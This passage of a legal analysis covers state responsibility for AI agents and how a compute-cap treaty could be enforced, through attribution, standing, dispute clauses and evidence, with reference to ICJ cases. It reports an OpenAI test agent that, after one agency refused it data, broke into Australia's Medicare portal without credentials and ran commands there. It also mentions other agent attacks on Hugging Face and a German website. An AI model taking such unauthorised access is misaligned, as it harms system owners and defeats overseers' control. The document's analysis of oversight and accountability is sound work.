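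| Command | A commander who knew or should have known what kind of acts the system would carry out, and took no reasonable steps to prevent unlawful use | Not met for NotPetya, because the chain of authorisation is undocumented |

Distinguishing the three tests helps to sort evidence, but State A should not accept them as conditions it must meet. Article 4 requires only that some organ of State B acted, so State A need not name the unit. The third test, the commander's state of mind, comes from criminal trials and matters mainly there. If a court required all three, a state could defeat most claims by keeping its orders secret.

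The debate about machines matters less for a company's agent. If the company's conduct does not count as the state's, neither does its agent's, however autonomous the agent is. The claimant must then show that the state instructed the conduct or adopted it as its own, or that the government failed to prevent it.

### Whether an accident can violate sovereignty

Even when conduct is attributable to a state, it must also breach one of that state's obligations. A breach does not generally require intent, but a particular obligation can. When an AI agent enters a foreign government's computers, the obvious obligation is to respect the other state's sovereignty. In *Two nodes of interaction between AI and the obligation to respect state sovereignty* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Tsvetelina van Benthem imagines a state that uses an AI model for defence. Without the knowledge of those who deployed it, the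 model mounts an operation that interferes with another state's sovereignty. She asks whether the obligation contains an element of intent that would excuse the first state.

Older cases about land suggest that a state can violate another's sovereignty without meaning to. In 2015, the International Court of Justice ruled on a dispute in which Nicaragua had sent troops and dredgers to a strip of ground that it and Costa Rica both claimed. The court decided that the ground belonged to Costa Rica and held that Nicaragua had violated Costa Rica's territorial sovereignty, without asking whether Nicaragua had meant to. If a mistaken belief about a border is no excuse, it is hard to see why a mistaken belief about what an AI agent would do should be one. But Nicaragua had sent its people there deliberately, and a government could argue that an unforeseen act by software is different.

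On the use of force, internationallaw.blog's *artificial intelligence causation and state responsibility in cyberspace* (2026) similarly describes a shift in focus from a state's intentions to the effects of its conduct. It says that AI reinforces this shift because opaque systems make mental states hard or impossible to establish. This is persuasive as a practical point, since a rule that required proof of intent would reward states for delegating decisions to systems that nobody can explain.

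A claimant should still choose its rule carefully. The ban on intervening in another state's affairs covers only coercion, and it is difficult to coerce a government by accident. A claim based on sovereignty doesn't require coercion, but it faces two other problems. First, governments disagree about whether sovereignty is a binding rule in cyberspace, and the United Kingdom has denied that it is. Kurosaki (2026), in *The AI Sovereignty Paradox*, explains the split as a trade-off, since a state that accepts the rule gains protection from foreign intrusions and a state that rejects it keeps more freedom to carry out its own. Second, it is unclear how serious an intrusion must be. Van Benthem cites two ways of violating sovereignty from the Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations: infringing territorial integrity, and interfering with or usurping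 inherently governmental functions. The manual's experts could not agree whether an intrusion that damages and disables nothing infringes territorial integrity.

### The OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal

An incident in Australia raises all of these questions. At about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June 2026, eastern Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives this timeline, based on documents tabled in parliament. Other accounts date the breach to 18 June because it was still that day in the United States.

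OpenAI had set the agent to research public spending on medicines in an internal test. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, then turned to the portal. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles as saying that it chose to "scale the fence" after a refusal. Without an account or password, the agent got the server to carry out instructions, read parts of internal program files, listed others, and created a small test file. OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records.

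OpenAI found the breach almost eight weeks later, while reviewing its models' past activity. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir de inmediato cuando un agente se salga de control* (2026) gives the date as 11 August, and the tabled documents show OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, Australian time. The company notified Australia on 10 September, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, noticed the email the next afternoon.

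None of the grounds for attributing a company's conduct to a state seems to apply to the United States here. OpenAI is not an organ of the United States, and a company testing its own product exercises no governmental power. Cory Alpert, a former Biden White House staffer, writes in the Lowy Institute's *Hostile acts without intent* that there is no suggestion that Washington ordered the intrusion, and that OpenAI does not appear to have ordered it either. There is also no sign that the United States adopted the agent's conduct. Alpert notes that the White House has promoted American AI to allies as "trusted technology", but promoting an industry is far from accepting a particular intrusion as the state's own conduct.

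If a United States government agency had run the same agent for the same research, attribution would be simple. The agency is an organ of the state, so it would not matter that the agent had ignored its limits. Australia would still have to show a breach, and its case for one would be modest. The agent altered no statistics and did not stop the portal from working, so Australia would have to persuade a court that reading internal files and leaving a test file on a government server is enough to violate sovereignty.

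### Australia's response, and the claim it might have made

Australia directed its public complaints at OpenAI. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, of Australia's "extreme concern" and said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long' to reveal agents breached Medicare systems*. His government set up a taskforce, which was also to consider whether anyone had committed a crime. In October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary committee, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

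On 10 November Albanese accepted all the recommendations of a rapid review. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* lists mandatory reporting by AI companies, a regulator that can impose significant penalties, and possible changes to criminal law. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties after Medicare hack* adds that the options include an offence of failing to prevent misconduct by AI models. It also reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

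No report has surfaced of Australia addressing a claim to the United States, although officials may have raised the matter privately. Australia's public diplomacy was more general. On 21 September it joined more than 20 other countries in backing the Finnish and Norwegian leaders' call for control of frontier AI, and three days later Albanese raised the breach at the United Nations, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push*. Australia did not invoke American responsibility on either occasion.

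If Australia had wanted to bring a claim, its best argument would have been that the United States failed to exercise due diligence over activity on its territory. Australia would have had to persuade the United States or a court that this duty applies to computer networks, that the agent operated from American territory, and that the harm was serious enough. The Tallinn Manual limits the duty to operations with serious adverse consequences for the other state, and American lawyers would have quoted Marles's public description of the impact as "relatively minor".

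Knowledge would have been even harder to prove. OpenAI did not notice the intrusion until August, so the United States government can hardly have known about it in June. Australia would have had to argue that the government should have foreseen this kind of behaviour. But the other incidents van Benthem lists became public only after June. OpenAI agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July, and the hijacking of a German website in the spring came to light in September. Australia would have needed other evidence of a warning before June, perhaps from developers' own safety reports.

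Australia would also have had to say what a careful government would have done, such as requiring developers to isolate agents during tests or to report intrusions quickly. Its own law required neither. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic told the Australian parliament that notification was at their discretion. The Straits Times quotes Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, as saying that Australia has "no federal oversight of AI models". Once Australia passes the law it plans for 2027, it can at least cite measures that a government has found practicable.

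The delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach might have supported a narrower claim. In *Corfu Channel*, Albania was responsible because it knew of the mines and gave no warning. OpenAI knew of the breach for about four weeks before it told Australia, but a company's knowledge does not count as its government's knowledge. If American officials had learned of the breach in August and kept quiet, Australia could have complained about their silence without attributing the agent's conduct to the United States. A second intrusion of the same kind would give Australia a stronger case than the first, because the United States government cannot plausibly deny that it has known of the risk since September 2026.

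## Who may bring a claim, and before which body

After the Medicare breach, Australia was an obvious claimant because the portal belonged to its government. A secret training run in State B has no obvious victim, because nothing has left the data centre and State A is in the same position as every other party to the treaty. Before a court will examine the run, State A has to show that it is entitled to complain (standing) and that State B has agreed to let that court decide the case (jurisdiction).

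A state with standing to bring a claim may still have no court that can decide it. In a 1995 case about East Timor, Portugal sued Australia for making a treaty with Indonesia over the territory's seabed. The International Court of Justice agreed that every state has an interest in the right of peoples to self-determination. But it declined to rule because it would have had to judge the conduct of Indonesia, which had not consented to the court's jurisdiction.

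### Injured states and other claimants

The Articles on State Responsibility divide claimants into injured states and everyone else. Under article 42 of the United Nations text, a state is injured if the other state owed the obligation to it individually, as in a treaty between two countries. If the state owed the obligation to a group, a member of the group is injured in either of these cases:

- **The breach specially affects it.** Suppose a state pollutes the high seas in breach of a treaty. The parties whose beaches the oil reaches are injured, and a landlocked party is not.
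- **The obligation is interdependent.** Each party performs on condition that the others do, so a breach radically changes the position of all of them. The standard example is a disarmament treaty.

Article 48 gives a narrower right to the other members of the group if the obligation protects a collective interest. Lawyers call such an obligation *erga omnes partes*, meaning that it is owed to all parties.

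| Basis of the claim | What the claimant must show | What it may demand |
|---|---|---|
| Specially affected state | An effect on itself that sets it apart from the other parties | An end to the breach, guarantees against repetition where circumstances require them, and reparation for its own injury |
| Interdependent obligation | A breach grave enough to change every party's position radically | The same, though it may have no financial loss to recover |
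| Obligation owed to all parties | That it is a party, and that the obligation protects a collective interest | An end to the breach, guarantees, and reparation for the injured state or the people the obligation protects |

An injured state may also take countermeasures. The law is unsettled on whether the other parties may do so, because article 54 only preserves their right to take "lawful measures" without defining which measures are lawful.

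### Where a compute cap fits

There is a good argument that a compute cap is an interdependent obligation. A government that accepts one gives up commercial and military advantages because its rivals give them up too. If State B trains a model at ten times the cap, State A's restraint just puts State A at a disadvantage. A party to an arms control treaty is in much the same position when another party builds forbidden missiles.

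But governments might also accept a cap because they fear that nobody could control a sufficiently large model. A state that believes this has reason to keep to the cap even if State B exceeds it, since a second oversized model would add to the danger. The cap would then resemble the ban on torture, which binds each party even when another party tortures. It would be an obligation owed to all parties but not an interdependent one.

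A real treaty would probably rest on both reasons, and the Articles let one obligation belong to both classes. The gravity of the breach would then matter more than how the obligation is classified. Article 42 treats every party as injured only if the breach radically changes the position of them all. The run of 10^26 FLOP plausibly does that, but a run five per cent over the cap or a report filed a month late almost certainly does not, and for those breaches State A would have to rely on article 48.

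It would be harder for State A to argue that the secret run specially affects it. It could say that, as State B's main military rival, it has more to fear from the model than other parties do. The Articles don't define how large a special effect must be, so State A could make this argument, but a court might find the fear speculative. State A would have a much stronger case if the model later attacked its hospitals, although it would have to connect the attack to the breach of the cap.

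The classification matters mainly if State A wants compensation for itself or wants to retaliate, because every party may demand that the run be stopped.

Drafters can settle who may claim in the treaty itself, because under article 55 a treaty's own rules on this take precedence. The Treaty of Versailles let "any interested Power" go to court over the Kiel Canal. When Germany turned away the steamship *Wimbledon*, four governments sued, including Japan, which had no particular stake in the voyage. In a treaty that caps compute, a sentence entitling every party to claim as an injured state would let any of them bring a claim over a breach of the cap.

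If the United States and China agreed by treaty to a cap on frontier AI, each would owe that obligation only to the other. States outside the treaty, such as Australia or Finland, could not bring a claim under it, even though a dangerous model might threaten them just as much. The two parties could also forgive each other's breaches.

### Claims by states that had suffered no harm

The International Court of Justice applied this idea in *Belgium v. Senegal* (2012). Hissène Habré, the former ruler of Chad, had lived in Senegal since losing power in 1990. Belgium, where some of his alleged victims had filed complaints, wanted Senegal to prosecute him for torture or extradite him, as the Convention against Torture requires. Senegal objected that none of the alleged victims had been Belgian at the time of the alleged acts.

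The court held that all parties to the treaty share an interest in preventing torture and in denying torturers a refuge, so any of them may demand that another comply. It therefore did not ask whether Belgium had a special interest. It reasoned that if one were required, in many cases no state could complain. Senegal lost and, with the African Union, set up a special tribunal that sentenced Habré to life imprisonment in 2016.

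Belgium had complainants living on its territory, but The Gambia had no comparable connection when it sued Myanmar in November 2019 over the killing and expulsion of the Rohingya, a mainly Muslim minority. Myanmar argued that the real claimant was the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a group of states that supported the case. It also argued that the specially affected state was Bangladesh, which had taken in hundreds of thousands of refugees. Bangladesh could not sue because it had rejected the dispute clause in the Genocide Convention, and Myanmar argued that The Gambia should not be able to get round this.

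In July 2022 the court rejected these objections, voting fifteen to one on standing. 20minutos' *CIJ escuchará caso de atrocidades contra los rohinya* reports that the court's president, Joan Donoghue, announced that any party to the convention may invoke another party's responsibility, including by starting a case. Other parties kept that right even though Bangladesh was affected.

In its final judgment on 19 November 2026, the court found by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide, its first such finding against any state, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Court Finds Myanmar Committed Rohingya Genocide* (2026). It also held that The Gambia could seek reparation on behalf of Rohingya victims, as article 48 provides. Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026) adds that eleven other countries had intervened on how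 to interpret the convention, without becoming parties to the dispute. In an AI case, states that did not want to sue State B could likewise give the court their reading of the cap.

These rulings would help State A, because otherwise no state could bring a claim over a run that has hurt nobody. State B would reply that the rulings concern treaties protecting human beings, in which the parties have no separate interests of their own. An arms control treaty balances the parties' own security interests, so perhaps only a state whose security has suffered should be able to sue.

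The court has never settled that point, but its 2014 judgment on whaling favours State A. The court ruled against Japan's whaling programme in the Antarctic. Australia had brought the case under a treaty that manages a shared resource, and claimed no injury of its own. However, Japan had not contested Australia's standing, so the court did not discuss it. A preamble that calls the control of frontier AI a common interest of all parties would strengthen State A's claim to standing.

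### Dispute clauses

Belgium could sue Senegal, and The Gambia could sue Myanmar, because the treaties they relied on contain dispute clauses. Under the Genocide Convention, either side of a dispute can take it to the International Court of Justice. The Convention against Torture requires the states to negotiate first, then allows them six months to organise an arbitration before either can go to the court. Senegal and Myanmar had consented to these clauses long before they were sued, by joining the treaties without objecting to them.

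The United States and China are parties to both treaties but have refused to be bound by the provisions on the court in their dispute clauses. An AI treaty could forbid such reservations, but the states with the leading developers might then refuse to join. The United States itself sued Iran over the Tehran embassy under optional protocols for settling disputes about diplomatic and consular relations. It withdrew from those protocols decades later, after other claimants had used them against it.

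Arms control treaties are a poor model for an agreement meant to let one state take another to the International Court of Justice. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, has no dispute clause. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows disputes to go to the court only if both sides agree. A treaty that capped compute and gave the court compulsory jurisdiction would therefore require the major powers to accept more than they usually have on weapons.

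Under article 29 of the Council of Europe convention on AI, parties must try to settle a dispute "through negotiation or any other peaceful means of their choice", which can include the Conference of the Parties, the regular meeting of the member governments. The article does not name a court, set a deadline or specify what happens if talks fail.

According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), the parties to a dispute must agree on any procedure for settling it, and they can turn to the Conference only by mutual consent, for a consultative and non-binding role. The Conference can also recommend how to interpret the convention. Parties need not follow its recommendations but should take them into account in good faith, and a claimant could quote a favourable one in negotiations.

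The convention leaves most oversight to an independent domestic body. Article 26 requires each party to have such a body, with enough powers, expertise and resources. Governments may use existing regulators, or even place the function within a government body if it is sufficiently distant from those it supervises. Domestic oversight may well produce more compliance than lawsuits would. But the body answers to its own legal system, and the convention gives other parties no right to make it investigate or act.

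### Declarations accepting the court in advance

If the AI treaty has no clause sending disputes to the International Court of Justice, State A can check whether both states have accepted the court's jurisdiction more generally. Under article 36 of the court's statute, a state may declare that it accepts jurisdiction over legal disputes with any other state that has done the same. About 75 of the 193 United Nations members have such a declaration in force.

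Among the five permanent members of the Security Council, only the United Kingdom accepts the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. Neither the Soviet Union nor Russia has ever made a declaration accepting it. China's previous government made one in 1946, which the People's Republic refused to recognise in 1972. France ended its acceptance in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand had sued it over nuclear tests in the Pacific. The United States announced its withdrawal in 1985, while Nicaragua's case about the contras was in progress. The United States and China, which have most of the leading AI developers, are therefore both outside the Court's compulsory jurisdiction.

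Even where a declaration exists, its exceptions may exclude an AI case. India's declaration excludes disputes about a multilateral treaty unless all the treaty's parties join the case or India specially agrees. Getting every party to join would be close to impossible for a widely ratified compute cap. A state that is sued can also rely on the exceptions in the suing state's declaration. If State A has excluded disputes about its national security, State B can use the same exclusion when State A sues.

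Governments also narrow their declarations after an unwelcome case. Japan excluded disputes about the living resources of the sea in 2015, the year after it lost the whaling case. The United Kingdom now excludes disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty also take part. It also requires six months' written notice of any claim, and it could exclude disputes about AI at any time before a state files one.

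If the United Kingdom ratified the Council of Europe convention and another party sued it under the declaration, the United Kingdom would probably rely on a further exception, which covers disputes that the two sides have agreed to settle by another method. The claimant could answer that the parties have not agreed on a method, because article 29 leaves the choice open. That seems the better reading, but nobody has tested it.

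### Consent after the dispute has begun

State B can also consent to a single case. Two governments that want a ruling, often about a border, can sign an agreement putting the question to the court. A claimant may also file without any basis for jurisdiction and invite the other state to accept, but the court takes no action unless that state does. *Corfu Channel* reached the court in a similar way. In 1947 the Security Council recommended that Britain and Albania take their dispute over the mines to the court. Britain filed alone, and the court treated a letter from Albania as acceptance.

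A government that has secretly broken a compute cap has little reason to write a letter consenting to jurisdiction. A government is more likely to consent when the facts are already public and it believes it has a good legal defence, for instance that the cap did not cover the kind of training involved.

State A also cannot easily get round State B's refusal by suing another state. If State C knowingly supplied the chips for the forbidden run, it could be responsible under article 16, which covers states that knowingly help another state commit a wrongful act. But the court would first have to decide that State B had broken the cap, and it refuses to make such a finding about an absent state. Portugal's claim in the East Timor case failed for this reason. State A would need to base its claim on an obligation that State C itself had broken, such as a treaty duty not to export chips to unapproved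 buyers.

### The Marshall Islands cases

The closest precedent for a small country suing major powers over a dangerous technology is not encouraging. The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons between 1946 and 1958, filed claims against all nine nuclear-armed states in April 2014, alleging that they had failed to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. It relied on article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for the states that were parties to it, and on customary law for the others.

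Only the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan had declarations in force accepting the court's jurisdiction. The Marshall Islands invited the other six states to consent, and none did. On 5 October 2016 the court dismissed the remaining three cases because no dispute had existed between the parties when the Marshall Islands filed. The judges split eight to eight on this point in the British case, so the president's casting vote decided it. They voted nine to seven in the Indian and Pakistani cases.

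The court reasoned that a state must have known, or could not have been unaware, that the claimant "positively opposed" its views. The Marshall Islands had relied mainly on a speech it gave at a conference in Mexico ten weeks before it filed, in which it declared that the nuclear-armed states were failing in their legal obligations. Britain had not attended the conference, and although India and Pakistan had, the court found the speech too general because it did not specify what either had done wrong.

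Crawford, the last rapporteur of the Articles and by then a judge, was among the dissenters. He thought that states had long been in dispute over nuclear disarmament, and that the Marshall Islands had taken a side before it sued. His view seems closer to how governments disagree about collective obligations, which is mostly at international conferences, but a claimant cannot safely rely on it as the law stands.

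State A can easily avoid this defect. The Gambia sent Myanmar a diplomatic note setting out its complaint a month before it filed, and the court treated Myanmar's silence as a sign of opposition. State A has to send State B a notice of claim anyway, and that notice would serve the same purpose if State A waits a reasonable time for an answer before it files. Under the court's test, Australia's public complaints about OpenAI would not have created a dispute with the United States, because they accused the company and not the US government.

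The cases ended before the court decided whether every party may enforce the duty to negotiate disarmament. The court also did not rule on another British objection, that it could not judge one nuclear power's conduct in the absence of the others. A government accused of racing ahead on AI could make the same argument if the obligation were to negotiate limits jointly. The argument would be much weaker if the obligation were a cap, because a state can break a cap by itself.

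### The decision on flight MH17

The Netherlands and Australia have got further against Russia, a permanent member of the Security Council, by going to a body that is not a court. On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board, most of them Dutch. In March 2022 the two governments took Russia to the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, over the crash. The agency's members elect 36 states to the Council.

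The claim was based on article 84 of the Chicago Convention of 1944, the main treaty on civil aviation. Under that article, any state concerned can ask the Council to decide a disagreement about the treaty if negotiation fails to settle it. Russia had accepted this by being a party to the treaty, so the claimants did not need its further consent.

Russia left the proceedings in 2024, complaining of bias and the lack of an independent investigation, according to Kommersant's *МИД России*. The Council continued without Russia and held in May 2025 that it had breached article 3 *bis*, which requires states to refrain from using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. This was the first time the Council had decided the merits of a dispute between states.

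The Council's ruling is not final. The Chicago Convention allows an appeal to the International Court of Justice, and under article 86 such an appeal suspends the Council's decision until the court rules. Russia announced an appeal on 18 September 2025. It filed its written case on 29 June 2026, according to *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation* by the Russian state agency TASS. Russia denies any role in the crash and objects that Council members represent governments and are not independent judges. In early November 2026 it was still describing the case as a means of exposing bias among the investigators, according to Prime's *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026).

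The objection that a council of governments is not independent has some force, since its members may vote for their allies. But the International Court of Justice rejected a similar objection in 2020, when it ruled on an appeal by four Arab states in a dispute with Qatar over closed airspace. The states argued that the Council of the International Civil Aviation Organization could not properly deal with the wider political quarrel behind the dispute. The court acknowledged that the Council consists of government representatives but still upheld the Council's jurisdiction. The right of appeal also gives the losing state a hearing before independent judges.

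The Chicago Convention is an attractive model for an AI treaty because the United States, China and Russia are all parties to it. They accept a compulsory dispute procedure there that they reject elsewhere, presumably because their airlines need the rest of the system. They might accept a similar clause in an AI agreement that gave members a comparable benefit, such as access to advanced chips. A technical council would also know more about computing than a panel of lawyers, although rival governments sitting on it would have strong interests in the outcome.

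MH17 also shows that a claim depends on what the treaty behind it covers. Ukraine had earlier raised the crash in a case against Russia under a convention on the financing of terrorism. In January 2024 the International Court of Justice held that the convention covers money and other assets but not the supply of weapons, so that part of the claim failed. A treaty on aviation or shipping may likewise give a state harmed by a foreign AI agent access to a court, but only if the harm fits that treaty's terms.

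### The Security Council

A state that has no court to hear its claim can still complain to the United Nations Security Council. The Biological Weapons Convention provides for this, and an AI treaty could too. State A wouldn't need State B's consent. If the Council found that the training run threatened international peace, it could order State B to stop and require every other UN member to impose sanctions. The Council can also act when a state ignores a judgment of the International Court of Justice.

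Any such decision by the Security Council needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto from a permanent member. A permanent member that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council is only recommending a peaceful settlement, which is why Britain did not vote on sending *Corfu Channel* to the court. Such a member may still vote on, and veto, binding measures.

In 1986 Nicaragua asked the Security Council to call for compliance with the judgment it had won against the United States. The United States vetoed the resolution, which had eleven votes in favour and three abstentions. In 2015 Russia vetoed a resolution to create a criminal tribunal for the downing of flight MH17, which also had eleven votes in favour and three abstentions.

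The United States and China could each veto Security Council action over their own breach of a compute cap, or over a breach by an ally. Since 2022 the General Assembly has met to debate every veto, normally within ten working days, so a state that casts one must expect public discussion of its reasons. The Assembly can condemn the breach and recommend a response, but it cannot override the veto.

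## Proving that a breach took place

Even if a court or tribunal has the power to decide the case, State B can deny that the training run happened. State A knows of the run only through its intelligence services. State B controls the data centre, the company's records and access to the people who built the model. No international court has police who could search the data centre.

### Who has to prove what

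In the International Court of Justice, a state that alleges a fact normally has to prove it. State A must prove that the run took place, how large it was and what connects it to State B's government. If State B pleads necessity, it must prove the facts behind that defence.

The rule is less strict when the alleged wrong is an omission. In a case decided in 2010, Guinea complained that the Democratic Republic of the Congo had denied a Guinean businessman, Ahmadou Sadio Diallo, his legal procedural protections. The court reasoned that a claimant can hardly prove that something did not happen, whereas a public authority can usually produce documents showing that it followed a procedure. State A could make the same argument if it claimed that State B never supervised the company, since a regulator that did so will have inspection reports and letters on file. The absence of such records would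 help State A, though it would not automatically prove the breach.

The court has few rules about which evidence it may admit, so the parties mostly argue about how much weight each item deserves. In its 2005 judgment on Uganda's military activities in the Congo, the court was wary of material that a party had prepared for the case or that came from a single source. It preferred records made at the time by people with direct knowledge, and it gave particular attention to statements by officials that went against their own state's interest. An email in which State B's minister congratulates the company on passing 10^26 FLOP would therefore carry far more weight than a technical analysis that State A commissions after filing.

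### How certain the judges must be

When Bosnia accused Serbia of genocide before the International Court of Justice, Bosnia argued for proof on the balance of probabilities and Serbia for proof beyond reasonable doubt. In 2007 the court held that a charge of exceptional gravity against a state needs "fully conclusive" evidence, and that the same standard applies to attributing the acts to the state. The court's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007) records that the court set this standard even though the duties in question are not criminal in nature. For the lesser charge, that Serbia had failed to prevent and punish genocide, the court required a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation.

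No court has decided how strong the proof must be that a state breached a compute cap. If State A accuses State B's government of secretly ordering a forbidden run, it is alleging bad faith on a matter of security, and the judges might well want nearly conclusive proof. State A's second claim, that State B failed to stop the run, may be easier to prove because accusing regulators of carelessness is a less serious charge.

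A case between Iran and the United States suggests how demanding the court can be about evidence. The United States had attacked Iranian oil platforms in 1988 and claimed self-defence, partly because one of its warships had struck a mine that it blamed on Iran. Its main evidence was that other mines moored in the same area carried serial numbers matching Iranian ones. In 2003 the court called this "highly suggestive, but not conclusive". Serial numbers on AI chips would have a similar weakness, because they could show that State B's company bought the chips but not what the chips computed.

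### When the other side holds the evidence

A claimant often cannot get direct proof of what happened on another state's territory. The International Court of Justice made some allowance for this in *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949), which concerned mines in Albanian waters.

Britain first tried to prove that two Yugoslav warships had laid the mines with Albania's help, but the court never established who laid them. Britain's witness, a naval officer named Kovacic, testified that he had seen mines being loaded onto the two ships in a Yugoslav port a few days before the explosions. The court declined to decide whether he was truthful, because his evidence was not enough even if he was. He had not seen anyone lay mines off Albania, and the court treated what he had heard from other people as allegation only.

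Britain's other argument was that Albania must have known. The court would not presume knowledge just because Albania controlled the waters, but it held that a victim in Britain's position may rely more freely on inference and circumstantial evidence, provided that the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt. It then assembled two sets of facts:

- **What Albania did.** It had watched the strait closely for months and had even fired towards British ships. When Britain swept the channel and found the minefield, Albania protested about the sweeping but not about the mines. It opened no investigation, although Greece immediately set up a commission.
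- **What Albania could see.** The nearest mine lay 500 metres from the shore, and laying the field would have taken more than two hours. The court sent its own experts to the site. On a moonless night they ran a blacked-out boat past a monastery where Albania said it had a look-out post, and observers there both heard and saw it.

Together these facts persuaded the court that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge.

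State A could build a similar case about the training run. It would look for the equivalents of the look-out posts: the state-owned grid company that connected the data centre, the ministry that licensed the chip imports, the regulator that visited another building on the same site. It would also watch how State B reacted to State A's note. The court said in 1949 that a state cannot answer a request for an explanation merely by pleading ignorance, and that it may have to explain, up to a point, how it used its own means of inquiry. If State B learns from the note that a company may have broken the cap and does not investigate, that failure is some evidence against it.

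### Refusing to produce documents

State A can ask the court to call for State B's records. If State B refuses, article 49 of the court's statute provides only that the court takes "formal note" of the refusal. The court cannot fine State B or seize the files.

The International Court of Justice may draw inferences from a state's refusal to produce evidence, but it has been reluctant to. In *Corfu Channel*, Britain cited naval secrecy in refusing to produce the orders under which its ships had sailed, and the court drew only conclusions that the events themselves supported. Serbia later blacked out parts of the minutes of its Supreme Defence Council as military secrets, and Bosnia asked the court either to demand the full text or to shift the burden of proof to Serbia. The court did neither. It said that Bosnia had plenty of other documents, notably from the criminal tribunal for the former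 Yugoslavia, and that it had "not failed to note" Bosnia's suggestion that it could draw inferences. The court's vice-president, Awn Al-Khasawneh, criticised this handling of the minutes in his dissent.

His criticism seems right given the incentives. A government that faces no penalty for refusing to hand over its files has reason to refuse whenever disclosing them would hurt its case more than leaving the suspicion unconfirmed. Bosnia could at least use evidence that prosecutors had spent years gathering and testing. A state alleging a secret training run would have no such archive, so the withheld records might be the only direct evidence.

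Other international bodies are firmer than the International Court of Justice (ICJ) when a state withholds evidence. World Trade Organization panels may infer that the missing information would have hurt the state's case, and the European Court of Human Rights does so fairly often when the state holds all the records. An AI treaty could adopt this firmer approach by including its own presumptions. Without them, State A would have to rely on the ICJ's looser approach.

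### Evidence from intelligence services

State A may be unwilling to show its best evidence. Under the court's statute, each side receives a copy of every document the other produces, and the court has no established procedure for showing secrets to the judges alone. If State A submitted an intercepted call, State B would learn which line State A was listening to. When the United States withdrew from Nicaragua's case in 1985, it said that much of its evidence was sensitive intelligence, which it would not present in public or to a court that included two judges from Warsaw Pact countries.

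A government can summarize its intelligence instead of releasing it. In the Dutch criminal investigation of flight MH17, the United States supplied a written account of its intelligence on the missile launch but kept the underlying satellite images secret. A summary protects the source, but judges cannot test it, and they have reason to be careful. In February 2003 the American secretary of state, Colin Powell, told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile laboratories for biological weapons, but inspectors never found any.

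Digital traces are also easy to misread. Malik and colleagues point to a warning in the Tallinn Manual that an operation's links to a government's networks are usually not enough to attribute it to that government, since an intruder may have taken over the networks. They would accept several independent markers that point the same way. For the NotPetya malware, an American indictment of six Russian military intelligence officers cited a reused password-stealing tool, data-wiping code from earlier Russian operations, and servers that overlapped with a 2016 intrusion into the World Anti-Doping Agency. The indictment made much of this evidence public, but only in October 2020, more than three years after the attack. The Volt Typhoon campaign, which the United States attributes to China, left much weaker traces because the intruders used the victims' own software.

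A court is unlikely to exclude evidence because of how State A got it. Britain found the Corfu minefield by sweeping Albanian waters without permission. The court held that the sweep violated Albania's sovereignty but still relied on the evidence it produced. State A would risk a counterclaim, however, if it got its evidence by breaking into State B's computers. A treaty can reduce that risk by listing intelligence gathering among the parties' means of verification. The draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) expressly includes satellite, aerial, cyber and signals intelligence.

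Intelligence is probably most useful as a lead. Once State A knows where the data centre is, it can buy commercial satellite pictures, search company filings and look for former employees, then use that material in court without disclosing the intercept.

### What a run of 10^26 FLOP leaves behind

The size of the run determines how much there is to find. Suppose each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is roughly what an Nvidia H100 manages at 40 per cent of its maximum speed:

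- 10^26 operations ÷ 4 × 10^14 operations per second = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds
- 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds ÷ 86,400 seconds in a day ≈ 2.9 million chip-days
- 2.9 million chip-days ÷ 30,000 chips ≈ 96 days

The company would pass the hypothetical cap of 10^25 FLOP on the tenth day, so State A does not have to account for all 96 days.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to enforce AI agreements as the required computing power shrinks, gives a figure of about 10 megawatts for 10,000 H100s. At that rate, the company's 30,000 chips would draw 30 megawatts day and night and use about 70 gigawatt-hours over the run. All that electricity turns into heat, so the building needs cooling equipment that a satellite can see. The company would also leave purchase records, customs forms, grid connections and construction permits.

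The people who work on an AI project can also be evidence of a breach. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counted 287 contributors named in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, 529 in Meta's on Llama 3 and 1,254 in Google's on Gemini. These figures leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centres. But State B could use a much smaller and more carefully chosen team, and AI systems that write code make that easier.

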